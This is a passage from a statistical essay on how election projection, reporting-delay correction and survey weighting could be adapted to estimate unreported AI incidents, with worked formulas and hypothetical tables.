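Some of the reasons a station reports late are on record before voting starts, such as whether it is rural and how many voters are on its list. Other reasons are not on record. For example, officials and party representatives may argue over the result and hold up the report because of the votes it contains, so those stations are missing not at random. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a larger sample would not remove the bias, since the extra stations would be subject to the same delays. The 2021 design instead added stations where reports were likely to be late or scarce. The usual number was 20 per district, but districts two time zones behind the capital got 30, as did those in Guerrero, a state with a history of very low response.

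They then filled in the missing stations in two ways. One copies results from stations that have reported:

1. Fit a regression that predicts a station's votes from the size of its voter list and the results of the main parties, with rough averages standing in for the blanks at first.
2. Predict the votes at every station, missing or not, after adding some randomness to the regression's coefficients.
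3. For each missing station, find the few reported stations with the closest predictions, pick one at random and copy its actual votes.
4. Repeat the process to create 15 complete data sets, and make an estimate from each.

The 15 estimates differ because the copied votes differ, and that variation measures some of the uncertainty due to missing data. The standard rule for combining them is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)B$$

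where *T* is the total variance, *W* is the average variance within each completed data set, *B* is the variance between their estimates and *m* is the number of data sets, here 15. Someone who filled in the blanks once and treated the result as real data would leave out *B*, and the range would be too narrow.

The other method works on whole districts. Before the election, the researchers used the 2018 results to sort Mexico's 300 districts into broad groups of similar districts, then into smaller and smaller ones. If a district had sent no data, they used the average of the smallest group that contained it and had some data. They gave this average only the weight of a single polling station with 750 voters, so that it would not count as strong evidence. They also widened the ranges when much of the sample was missing. With over 90% of the sample received, they calculated a 95% range in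 the ordinary way, but with 70–80% received they used the formula for a 97% range, because simulations had shown that the ordinary range would miss the true result too often.

The first estimates, at 6:30 p.m., used reports from only three stations. The copying method had nothing to copy for some candidates and coalitions, so it filled in zeros and gave narrow ranges around a worthless answer, while the district method gave suitably wide ranges. The two began to agree at around 8:30 and agreed fully by the final estimate. Their agreement is reassuring, but both methods assume that late stations resemble early ones with the same recorded traits, so both could be wrong in the same direction. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that even a small bias could make a nominal 95% range contain the truth much less than 95% of the time.

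If an AI incident database has never received a report in Indonesian, a program may treat the lack of reports as zero harm and give that estimate a narrow uncertainty range.

### The Washington Post's prediction intervals

The Washington Post has put more work than most into the uncertainty ranges around its forecasts. *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020) described an early version of its model, which predicted turnout from partial results, and tested it on Virginia's 2019 state elections. The model used in the 2020 presidential election started with each county's 2016 vote. It estimated how changes since 2016 related to demographics in counties that had finished counting, then applied that relationship to the rest. According to its project page, the Post's *elex-live-model* estimates how many votes are outstanding and, in general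 elections, how they will split between the parties.

The ranges come from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to decide how wide a range to put around its next forecast. In the basic version, the analyst fits a model to some of the finished counties and uses it to "forecast" *n* other finished counties, whose results are known. The analyst then sorts the errors by size and takes the one at position

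$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where *α* is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% range with 99 test counties, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is six points, a forecast of 52% becomes a range of 46% to 58%. The Post used a more flexible version, in which the range can be wider for some counties than others, or lopsided.

The data need not follow a bell curve, but they must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Election-night returns are not exchangeable, so the Post's data scientists assumed that similar counties would shift in similar ways from their 2016 results, and relied less on that assumption as more counties finished reporting. They also ran the model on every presidential election since 1992. Its predictions closely matched the results, according to Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians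 and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021).

A biased reporting order can make the ranges much less reliable, as a harder test shows. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) supposed that only the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone had reported in 2020, and forecast the change in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957. Ranges meant to contain the true change 90% of the time did so for 74.3% of those counties with one type of regression and 78.2% with another. Giving more weight to Eastern counties that had resembled the target county in 2016 raised the figures to between 82.0% and 84.0%, so the corrected ranges still missed about one county in six instead of the intended one in ten.

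Their mathematics shows why similarity helps. If $w_i$ is the weight on known case *i*, between 0 and 1, the shortfall in coverage is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

where $d_i$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the pattern of the data would change if case *i* and the unknown case swapped places. Suppose there are 50 similar counties with a *d* of 0.05 and 50 dissimilar ones with a *d* of 0.5. With full weight on all 100, the shortfall could be as large as 27 percentage points. Cutting the weight on the dissimilar counties to 0.1 reduces the limit to about 9. In practice nobody knows the *d* values, so the analyst has to judge in advance which cases are alike.

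Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the errors guide the correction instead. After each result comes in, their method updates the miss rate it aims for:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest range missed and 0 if it did not. With a target *α* of 0.1 and their step size *γ* of 0.005, a miss lowers the next aim by 0.0045, which widens the range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. When they fed in counties by time zone, from east to west, ordinary ranges missed far too often each time the zone changed, while the adaptive ones still hit close to 90% of the time.

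The adaptive method needs many prompt results. Its guarantee holds however the data change, but with these settings it only puts the long-run miss rate within about six percentage points of the target after 3,000 results. After 300 results the margin is 60 points, which is too wide to be useful, although the method did much better than that in practice. Gibbs and Candès describe delayed results as an open problem. A report might take years to reach an AI database, as the one about the Kansas police officer who tracked his wife did, and an unreported incident never produces a result.

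By 2024, the Post's team had judged its earlier model unstable, partly because the pattern of errors changes from one election to the next. Cherian, Bronner and Candès, in *Election modeling in 2024*, describe a replacement that combines two forecasts for each county. One uses the county's past vote, racial make-up and education, with finished counties as the guide. The other starts from the votes already counted there and corrects for how late votes usually differ in that state. The better a forecast's record, the more weight it gets:

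$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\sigma_h^2 f + \sigma_f^2 h}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

Here *f* and *h* are the two forecasts, and $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_h^2$ are their error variances. If *f* is a four-point lead with a typical error of three points, and *h* is a one-point lead with a typical error of one point, the combined forecast is a lead of 1.3 points. To set the range, the team refits the model to many resampled versions of the data and adds errors drawn from the conformal step. The range then allows both for a badly fitted model and for counties whose results differ from what a well-fitted model predicts.

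### Translating the methods to AI incidents

All these methods were designed for elections, and their accuracy on election nights doesn't guarantee accuracy for AI incidents. Their inputs do have counterparts in incident reporting, though. Past results correspond to each group's past reporting, similar counties to similar groups whose reports are complete, and uncounted votes to the reports a database is still likely to receive.

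A hypothetical database covers three sectors. Software firms and insurers have finished reporting for the year, but hospitals have not.

| Sector | Last year's final reports | This year so far | Projected final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Insurers | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Hospitals | 80 | 10 | 96 |
| Total | 330 | 370 | 456 |

The analyst starts with last year's 80 hospital reports and must estimate how much that number has grown. Reports rose by 50% at software firms and 20% at insurers. Hospitals may be more like insurers, since both keep confidential records and answer to regulators. If so, the projection is 80 × 1.2, or 96 reports. Ten have arrived, so 86 are outstanding. Hospitals make up under 3% of the reports received so far but 21% of the projected total, so an analyst who relied on the early reports alone could wrongly conclude that AI in hospitals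 caused almost no trouble.

Using insurers as the model for hospitals is a judgement, and using software firms instead would change the projection to 120. Good records of past reporting would help, but most incidents in the public databases have no start date for the harm. A second forecast could be based on how complete hospital reports usually are by this time of year, which would require the kind of delay distributions used in disease surveillance.

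A range for the 96 is harder to justify. The conformal formula needs at least nine comparable past projections to give a finite 90% range, and three sectors would take three years to produce that many. The Post had about 3,000 counties in one night. Dividing the sectors more finely would produce more cases, but many would contain only one or two incidents. Large changes are also more common than in elections, where a ten-point gain for a party is a landslide. The number of hospitals using a particular AI tool could easily double in a year.

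### No register and no final count

Elections have two advantages that AI incidents usually lack: a voter register and a final count.

The electoral register gives the number of people who could vote at each polling station, and the authority knows which stations should report. If a station has sent nothing by 10 p.m., everybody knows its votes are missing. But a hospital that has sent nothing to an AI incident database may have had no incidents, may have had ten and reported none, or may not use AI at all.

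In terms of the formula for report counts, an election has a known exposure *E* and a reporting probability *p* of almost one. Only *F*, the share of reports that have arrived, is well below 100% on election night, and it approaches 100% within days. Election-night methods were therefore designed for late results and cannot estimate how many results will never arrive. In the example, the 96 hospital reports might represent 100 incidents or 10,000, and the table doesn't show which. If hospitals reported one incident in 50 last year, a projection from past reports assumes that they will do so again.

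Election forecasters can check their projections against the final count and learn from their mistakes. The count can be disputed, as it was in Bolivia, but people can at least argue over the same tally sheets. A database's staff could run a weaker version of this check by projecting the eventual total for 2024 from the file as it stood at the end of that year, then comparing the projection with the number of 2024 incidents now on file. The Post tested its method on past elections in the same way. But the database check would only test forecasts of reported incidents, so a method could pass every year while most incidents remained unreported. Changes in what editors look for, such as Atherton's search of the Kosovo press, would also make the results harder to interpret.

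Defenders of the analogy can reply that a regulator's list of deployers could partly replace the register. Suppose a health regulator knows of 200 hospitals that use AI and asks each one for a yearly return, even if it has nothing to report. By the deadline, 120 have answered.

| Hospitals | On the list | Returned | Incidents in returns | Average per return | Projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
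| Small | 150 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Large | 50 | 20 | 40 | 2 | 100 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60 | 0.5 | 130 |

The regulator has 60 incidents on file. Scaling up by 200/120 gives 100, but this ignores that large hospitals are 30 of the 80 that haven't reported and only 20 of the 120 that have. Projecting each size separately gives 130, because the 30 missing large hospitals probably account for about 60 incidents between them. Survey researchers would get the same answer by weighting the hospitals that replied. The calculation depends on the list, because without it nobody would know that 30 large hospitals were missing.

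Requiring hospitals to report zeros is as important as having the list. If only hospitals with incidents had to report, a missing report could again mean either that there were no incidents or that the report was late, and projecting from the hospitals that reported to those that hadn't would overstate the total.

This reply answers the objection only in part. If hospitals stay silent because they had a bad year, like the Mexican stations that report late because of a dispute over the votes, the projection of 130 is too low. It also includes only incidents that hospitals notice and attribute to AI, so an undetected error by an AI scribe would be missing even if all 200 replied. To calculate a rate, a regulator would also need to know how much each hospital uses AI, which a list of hospitals doesn't include. No regulator can list the scammers who clone voices, or everyone who asks a chatbot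 for medical advice at home. The analogy works best where operators need a licence and must file regular returns, as robotaxi companies often do, and worst for anonymous misuse.

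## The case for delay correction: estimating reports still to come

A recent month can look quiet because its reports are late. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly copies of ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. For the week of 17 June 2024, the copy from 30 June listed 445 events in Africa, while the copy from 24 December listed 870. The other 425 events had happened that same week but reached the database later.

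If reports for earlier weeks arrived at a steady pace, an analyst can estimate how many are still missing for the latest week. Epidemiologists do this with case counts. Insurers do it with claims because they have to set aside money for losses customers haven't reported yet. For AI incidents, the method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a register of deployers. The incident database's history is enough, as long as it records when each incident happened and when it first appeared in the database.

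ACLED overwrites an event's timestamp whenever an editor changes the entry, which erases the date the event was first added. Razakason and colleagues therefore had to download the data every Sunday for almost a year and look for new entries. Anyone measuring delays in an AI incident database may have to do the same.

### The reporting triangle

A reporting triangle sorts incidents by the month they happened and how long they took to be reported. The triangle below shows a hypothetical database at the end of April. Each row follows one month's incidents, and the numbers are running totals.

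| Month of incident | Reports by end of same month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 48 | 72 | 90 | 99 |
| February | 46 | 80 | 100 | |
| March | 56 | 88 | | |
| April | 70 | | | |

The last number in each row is the count on file today: 99, 100, 88 and 70. April's incidents have had at most a month to be reported, while January's have had at least three, so the apparent fall in incidents may not be real.

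To fill in the blanks, the analyst measures how fast the earlier rows grew. The rows for January to March had 150 reports between them by the end of the same month and 240 a month later, so they grew by a factor of 1.6. The next step, from 152 to 190, is a factor of 1.25, and the last, from 90 to 99, is a factor of 1.1. If nothing arrives after three months, the final totals will be:

- February: 100 × 1.1 = 110
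- March: 88 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 121
- April: 70 × 1.6 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 154

After correction, the count rises every month, from 99 in January to 154 in April. Insurers call this calculation the chain ladder.

April's three factors multiply to 2.2, which means that about 45% of a month's reports arrive by the end of that month. The general formula divides the reports so far by the share expected by now:

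$$\hat{N}_t = \frac{C_t}{F(a_t)}$$

Here $C_t$ is the number of reports so far for month *t*, $a_t$ is the time since that month, and *F* is the share expected by then.

*Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) applied this formula to cyber incidents at US companies, which can take years to become public. Marriott's major 2014 breach, for example, was disclosed in 2018. The raw counts fell in the most recent years, but the corrected counts had been rising since 2016. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar reversal in the data breach notices that companies must send to state attorneys general. In eight states, raw counts fell after 2020 while corrected counts rose. A politician who cites a recent drop in AI incidents as proof that a policy is working could be mistaking a reporting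 delay for a real decline.

### Putting a range around the estimate

The estimate of 154 for April looks more precise than it is. One extra report in April would have raised it by 2.2, and the last growth factor comes from January alone.

A Bayesian nowcast uses thousands of plausible reporting patterns instead of one set of growth factors. The analyst starts with a prior, a rough statement, made before seeing the data, of which patterns are believable. A computer then finds patterns that fit both the prior and the filled part of the triangle. For each pattern, it draws random counts for the blank cells and adds up the row. If the middle 95% of the totals for April ran from 120 to 200, that would be the estimated range for April.

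Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, tested delay correction on breaches collected by the Identity Theft Resource Center in the United States. ("IBNR" is the insurers' term for "incurred but not reported".) They modeled the count for each combination of month and delay length with a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than a Poisson distribution. The distribution's parameters vary with both month and delay length. They fitted the model to the reports on file at the end of 2022, then checked it against reports that arrived in 2023. They left out delays of more than a year.

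They give the monthly results as costs, at $4.35 million per breach. Dividing by that figure gives the counts:

| Month of breach | On file at end of 2022 | Nowcast | Actual total within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 75 | 77 | 77 |
| September 2022 | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| November 2022 | 71 | 155 | 146 |
| December 2022 | 155 | 264.5 | 272 |
| All of 2022 | 1,309 | 1,722 | 1,681 |

The nowcast for the year was about 2% too high, while the raw count was 22% too low. The worst monthly estimate, for September, was 22 breaches too high. These results are impressive, but the paper gives the size of the six-year data set as 859 breaches, which is impossible if 2022 alone had 1,681.

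Xu and colleagues also report a typical error of 3.0 for their model and 26.1 for the chain ladder. December probably accounts for much of the difference. Only 5 of January's 91 breaches surfaced in the month they happened, compared with 155 of December's 272. An analyst who applied January's share to December would have estimated about 2,800 breaches from those 155 reports. The comparison may not be entirely fair, however. Xu and colleagues also tried an "over-dispersed" Poisson model, which, as Avanzi and colleagues point out, should give the same estimates as the chain ladder. Xu and colleagues report an error of 16.6 for it, so they may not have run the two models on equal terms.

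Sangari and Dallal used a non-Bayesian method over longer delays and had more mixed results. They used the data on file at the end of 2017 to predict what would be on file a year later. The predictions were close for older incidents and too low for more recent ones. When they repeated the test a year later, the predictions were mostly too high, except for the latest months. The correction got the direction of the trend right, but the size of the adjustment changed substantially from one year to the next.

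### How long AI incidents take to surface

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured delays for two kinds of incident in AIID. For 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, the mean delay was 170 days. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% were captured within four months.

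For the self-driving cars, they fitted a log-normal curve, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Its centre, *μ*, is 2.84 and its spread, *σ*, is 2.59. If the delays are in days, these values give

$$\text{median} = e^{\mu} \approx 17 \text{ days}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2} \approx 490 \text{ days}$$

The median and mean differ so much because the delays vary so widely. One standard deviation multiplies or divides the delay by 13, so about two-thirds of delays fall between 1.3 and 228 days. A crash that surfaces after eight years affects the median no more than one that surfaces after eight weeks, but it raises the mean far more. Under this curve, about 4% of delays last more than five years, and they account for nearly four-fifths of the mean.

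Abraham and colleagues discarded delays of more than five years as invalid, so that part of the curve is extrapolation. This helps explain why the curve's mean is nearly three times the 170 days they measured. The parameters are also easy to misread. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, warn that *μ* is not the logarithm of the mean. Treating it that way here would give an average delay of 17 days.

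Correcting a count depends on the share of reports that have arrived by a given age. On the fitted curve, this share is 59% after 30 days, 82% after six months and 88% after a year. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months because 95% of the delays they had observed were six months or less, but their curve takes more than three years to reach 95%. If the curve is right, the count for a month that ended eight months ago is still missing about 15% of its reports, and their method leaves it uncorrected.

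A single smooth curve may also have the wrong shape. Sangari and Dallal found two peaks in their cyber data. They interpreted the first as incidents that companies discovered right away, between 8% and 18% of the total, and the second as incidents that took much longer to discover and disclose. Self-driving cars could show a similar pattern if some crashes make the news the next day and others become public through a lawsuit. Abraham and colleagues chose the log-normal because it fitted better than two alternatives, but none of the three curves can have two peaks.

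For deepfakes, they used the observed delays directly and multiplied the latest month's count by no more than five. The cap stops a handful of early reports from producing a huge estimate, but they acknowledge it will make the estimate too low if long delays are more common than the data show.

The curve also has to use the same end date as the count. The ABC's story about the AI scribe took five weeks to become an AIID entry. A curve based on publication dates would leave out those five weeks, so it would undercorrect a count of database entries.

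### Why delays on file look too short

The reporting delays in a database are a biased sample, because a recent incident appears there only if it was reported quickly. Statisticians call this right truncation.

Suppose 10 incidents happen every month. Half are reported in the same month and half exactly a year later, so the average delay is six months. After two years, the file contains 120 quick reports, five for each of the 24 months, but only 60 slow ones, because the second year's slow reports haven't arrived yet. The average delay among the reports on file is therefore four months.

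Growth makes the bias worse. If the number of incidents doubles to 20 a month in the second year, the file contains 180 quick reports and still only 60 slow ones, and the average delay falls to three months. Reporting appears to be getting faster, although it hasn't changed. An analyst who trusted the file would conclude that 75% of reports arrive in the first month, when the true share is 50%, and would correct recent counts by too little.

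To remove the bias, Charniga and colleagues advise dividing the probability of each delay by the probability that the analyst could have seen the incident at all:

$$P(\text{delay} = d \mid \text{on file at age } a) = \frac{f(d)}{F(a)}$$

Here *f(d)* is the true share of reports with delay *d*. In the example, an incident from last month has a 50% chance of being reported quickly and a 50% chance of being on file by now. Dividing the first by the second gives 100%. Any report already on file for last month's incidents must be quick, so these reports provide no evidence about how common quick reports are.

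Sangari and Dallal's solution starts with the longest delays and works towards the shortest. In the version with growth, 120 incidents on file are old enough to have been reported after a year, and 60 of them were, which is 50%. The second year's 120 reports are therefore only half of that year's eventual total of 240. Adding the first year's 120 gives 360 incidents, of which 180 were reported quickly. That is also 50%, which matches the true pattern.

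Delay correction can't recover delays longer than the database's history. If some incidents take three years to surface, two years of data will contain none of them, and the analyst has to guess the rest of the delay distribution. Even the method that Charniga and colleagues recommend performed poorly in simulated epidemics that combined very fast growth with long delays. Self-driving incidents have long delays, and they may also grow very fast if AI use keeps growing quickly.

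### When one curve doesn't fit

Deepfakes and self-driving crashes surface at such different speeds that a single curve for all AI incidents would be wrong for both.

Suppose that each month's deepfakes eventually produce 100 reports, and so do each month's hospital errors. In the first month, 90 of the deepfake reports arrive but only 10 of the hospital reports. An analyst who pools them finds that half of all reports arrive in the first month, doubles both counts, and gets 180 deepfakes and 20 hospital errors. The total is right, but the split is wrong. If hospital errors then double, the first-month counts will be 90 deepfakes and 20 hospital errors, and the pooled estimate will rise from 200 to only 220, while the true total rises to 300.

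Serious incidents don't always surface first. In ACLED, events with more deaths appeared sooner, and events in countries with more restrictive governments tended to appear later. But Avanzi and colleagues found that larger data breaches were slower to surface, with about 80% surfacing within a year, compared with 90% of smaller ones. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) found that delays also differ by industry.

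AI databases often have too few incidents to estimate a separate curve for each group. AIID had no self-driving incidents in 57% of the months that Abraham and colleagues studied, and dividing those zero counts by any share still gives zero. Splitting the 75 incidents by company would create even more empty months. Charniga and colleagues recommend estimating the groups together in one model, which can use data from larger groups to inform the estimates for smaller ones. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) describes an extension of the chain ladder for disease surveillance in Brazil that allows each reporting region to have its own delays.

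Delays also change over time. In the states that Avanzi and colleagues studied, the share of breaches that surfaced in the quarter they happened fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. An analyst still using 30% in 2021 would have estimated less than half the true total, so Avanzi and colleagues advise against the basic chain ladder. Sangari and Dallal re-estimated their curve every month from a moving two-year window. This keeps the curve up to date, but the latest windows contain the least data, so they had to rely partly on the curve from the previous window.

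A new law can suddenly change how quickly incidents are reported. If hospitals have to start reporting AI incidents within 15 days, the share of reports that arrives in the first month might jump from 20% to 80%. An analyst still using the old delay curve would then estimate an eventual total of 400 reports from the first 80, instead of 100. Hospitals would probably also start reporting incidents they used to keep quiet, so the count would rise even if the analyst had the new delays right. Avanzi and colleagues avoided the worst of these problems by starting each state's data only after its law took effect. They started North Dakota's data later still, because its law dates from 2015 but its published notices begin in 2019.

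Backlogs can also distort delay estimates. In ACLED, about 84% of events appeared within 20 weeks, but it took 100 weeks to reach 90%. Many of the late events came from bulk uploads, when staff added many old events from one country on the same day. Razakason and colleagues removed these uploads before modelling the delays. Atherton's search for old cases in the Kosovo press could add a similar batch of long delays to AIID, which would be a poor guide to how quickly next month's incidents will surface. Abraham and colleagues want future models to let delays vary when editors or regulations change.

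### Reports that never arrive

Delay correction estimates only the incidents that somebody will eventually report, just as election-night projection estimates only the votes that will eventually be counted. An incident that nobody reports never enters the triangle, so it doesn't affect the growth factors. Xu and colleagues' nowcast could have predicted eventual reports just as accurately if companies had hidden nine out of ten breaches.

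## The case for weighting: standing in for incidents never reported

Pollsters estimate what millions of people think even though very few of the people they call respond. *Modern Polling*, a book chapter on the industry's problems, reports that in 2018 the New York Times and Siena College made 301,921 calls to get 5,612 responses, a response rate of under 2%. Pollsters weight the responses so that each respondent stands in for some of the people who did not respond. In the same way, each reported AI incident could stand in for some unreported ones. Unlike election-night projection and delay correction, weighting is meant to include incidents that nobody will ever report.

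### Counting some answers more than once

Suppose census figures imply that a poll should include 200 young people, but only 100 respond. The simplest fix is to count each of the 100 twice. Inverse-probability weighting extends this to cases with different chances of being observed. Applied to incidents, it gives

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{reports}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

where $\hat{N}$ is the estimated number of incidents and $\pi_i$ is the chance that incident *i* is on file. This is how 20 Swahili reports became 200 incidents in the earlier chatbot example: each report stood in for itself and nine others.

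The weighted estimate is right on average if the estimated chances of reporting are right and none of the true chances is zero. Weighting can't account for incidents that have no chance of being reported, because there are no reports of them to multiply. Jiao and colleagues found no cases of children becoming desensitised, so the weighted count of those cases is also zero.

Weighting is also unreliable when the chance of reporting is very small. A report of an incident that had a 2% chance of being reported counts as 50 incidents, and one that had a 1% chance counts as 100, so mistaking 2% for 1% doubles the report's weight. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, warns that estimates of this type are extremely sensitive to such errors. Survey researchers often "trim" the weights by capping them, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the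 bias. With AI incidents, the cap would apply to the least-reported groups, which most need correcting.

Pollsters know each person's chance of selection when they draw a random sample, but they have to estimate it for an online poll that anyone can join. *Making online polls more accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) describes the usual method. The analyst combines the online respondents with a representative sample or a census, then fits a regression that uses traits such as age and region to predict who ended up in the online poll. Each online respondent's weight is one divided by their predicted chance.

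This is hard to copy for AI incidents because there is no census of incidents to compare the reports with. An analyst can compare the deployers that reported with a full list of deployers, if a regulator has one. Otherwise the reporting probabilities have to come from outside the database, for example from audits.

### The Xbox polls

Post-stratification starts from the population instead of from each respondent's chance of answering. The analyst divides the population into cells, such as women over 65 in Ohio, estimates the answer within each cell, and weights each cell by its true size:

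$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j \hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of people in cell *j* and $\hat{y}_j$ is the estimate for that cell. Suppose 40% of men and 60% of women support a candidate. A poll that is 93% men would show 41.4% support. Weighting the results to match an electorate that is 47% men gives 50.6%.

Those proportions of men come from *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, which analysed a poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential race. Of its 345,858 respondents, 93% were men and 65% were aged 18 to 29, an age group that made up 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

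To correct them, the researchers used eight traits: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Every combination of these makes 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents, so many cells were empty or nearly so. A plain average within each cell would have been useless. They used multilevel regression with post-stratification instead, which lets small cells borrow information from similar ones. Arletti and colleagues give a simplified formula for the borrowing:

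$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{\bar{y}_j + \delta_j \bar{y}}{1 + \delta_j}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j \sigma_b^2}$$

The cell's own average is $\bar{y}_j$, the overall average is $\bar{y}$, $n_j$ is the number of respondents in the cell, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance within the cell and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between cells. If three of a cell's four respondents back a candidate with 50% support overall, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.0156, then *δ* is 4 and the estimate for the cell is 55%. With 400 respondents and the same 75% support, *δ* falls to 0.04 and the estimate is 74%.

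Wang and colleagues took the size of each cell from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. On the day before the election, their national estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the result, and their median error across the states and Washington, DC was 1.8 points. They estimated Barack Obama's support among women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

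This is strong evidence that weighting can correct a badly skewed sample. But it is one election, and the published analysis came after the result, although its cell sizes came from older data. The available traits were also unusually informative, because a person's party and previous vote leave little uncertainty about their next vote. The method assumes that respondents and non-respondents in the same cell would vote alike, which is plausible for people who match on all eight traits but much less so for people who match only on age and sex.

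If the missing-at-random assumption fails, the data are missing not at random, and the weights adjust for the wrong factors. *Modern Polling* gives the example of a customer who fills in a satisfaction survey because the service was terrible. Similarly, people post screenshots of a chatbot's worst answers because those answers were bad.

### What AI incident data would have to contain

| Method | What pollsters use | What an analyst of AI incidents would need |
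|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | Each person's chance of responding | Each group's chance of having an incident reported, none of them zero |
| Post-stratification | Population totals, and some answers in every cell | The number of deployers or amount of use in every cell, and some returns from each, including returns of zero incidents |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | Population totals, and traits that predict the vote | The same totals, and traits that predict how often AI does harm |

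Neither form of post-stratification can produce an incident rate from AIID or AIM alone. Both need an average within each cell, but these databases contain only cases where something went wrong, like a poll that records only Obama voters. Post-stratification could work on yearly returns from deployers, as in the 200-hospital example, because those with no incidents also reply. For public databases, the only option is to divide each group's number of reports by a reporting probability from another source.

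Even that requires knowing which group each incident belongs to. Jiao and colleagues did not record the country, developer, deployer or reporting channel for their 1,331 incidents involving children. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, has no fields for the source's language or the country of the incident or deployment. A single independent research site supplies the largest block of its sources. An analyst could weight by language or country only after going back to the original articles and adding the missing traits.

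The registry also gives each malware campaign or coordinated warning one record, however many victims it had. A weight of 20 on a campaign's record would mean an estimated 20 campaigns, not 20 victims.

The other gap is exposure. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to fraud with cloned voices by combining partial sources, such as census figures on age and survey figures on how many people encounter scams. They recommend giving no estimate if experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. That rule is also sensible for the probability that an incident is reported. Abraham and colleagues add Google searches as a measure of public attention, which could help when the chance of a report varies with the news.

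### Late answers as stand-ins for silent ones

In 1939, a researcher named Pace proposed a way to learn about people who never answer a survey by comparing those who answer quickly with those who answer only after several reminders. *Assessment of Non-Response Bias in Estimates of Alcohol Consumption* explains that the late respondents would have been non-respondents if the survey had stopped earlier, so they are the best available guide to the people who never answer. The idea became known as the "continuum of resistance".

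Weighting has worked in some studies of drinking and drug use. In several, late respondents were 21% to 68% more likely than early ones to binge drink every month, so researchers adjusted their estimates upwards to allow for the people who never replied.

*Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age* (Clarsen, Skogen and colleagues, 2021) reports a less encouraging result from a health questionnaire sent by email and text message to 38,458 residents of one Norwegian county, of whom 41.5% replied. The study compared people who replied within a week, after one reminder, and after two. Late respondents were younger, less educated and more often male, as the theory predicts, but the groups were nearly identical on ten measures of health and behaviour. The largest gap was in weekly drinking, reported by 21.3% of the earliest group and 18.7% of the latest.

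The people who never replied were probably quite different from those who did. About 52% of respondents had been to university or college, compared with 35% of the county's residents, and an earlier study in the same county had found considerably more illness among non-respondents. Late respondents would have been poor stand-ins for them, since answering after a second text message may only mean that someone was busy the first time.

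### What repeated letters can reveal

Repeated contact attempts still provide useful information, even if late respondents differ from those that never reply. Suppose a regulator writes to 1,000 deployers asking whether they had a serious AI incident last year, then sends a reminder to those that didn't reply. The regulator can't see the split in the bottom row.

| | Had a serious incident | Had none | Total |
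|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to first letter | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| Replied to reminder | 32 | 200 | 232 |
| Never replied | 128 | 200 | 328 |

Of the deployers that replied, 10.7% had an incident. The share is 9.1% among those that answered the first letter and 13.8% among those that answered the reminder, so deployers that had an incident seem slower to answer. If the regulator assumes that deployers that never replied had incidents at the same rate as the late ones, the overall estimate rises to 11.7%. This closes only about a tenth of the gap to the true figure of 20%.

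Miao, Li and Sun (2021) show in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* why the replies alone can't determine the share of deployers with an incident. The regulator has four numbers (40, 400, 32 and 200) but five unknowns: that share, and the chance of replying to each letter for deployers with and without an incident. Many combinations of values for these unknowns fit the replies equally well.

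Their solution is to assume that an incident has the same effect on the odds of replying to both letters. (The odds are the chance of replying divided by the chance of not replying.) For each type of deployer, the odds of answering the first letter are then

$$\frac{\text{replies to first letter}}{\text{replies to reminder}} - c$$

with the same *c* for both types. That gives 40/32 − *c* for deployers with an incident and 400/200 − *c* for those without. Dividing first-letter replies by these odds gives the number of each type that ignored the first letter, and the two numbers have to add up to 560:

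$$\frac{40}{1.25 - c} + \frac{400}{2 - c} = 560$$

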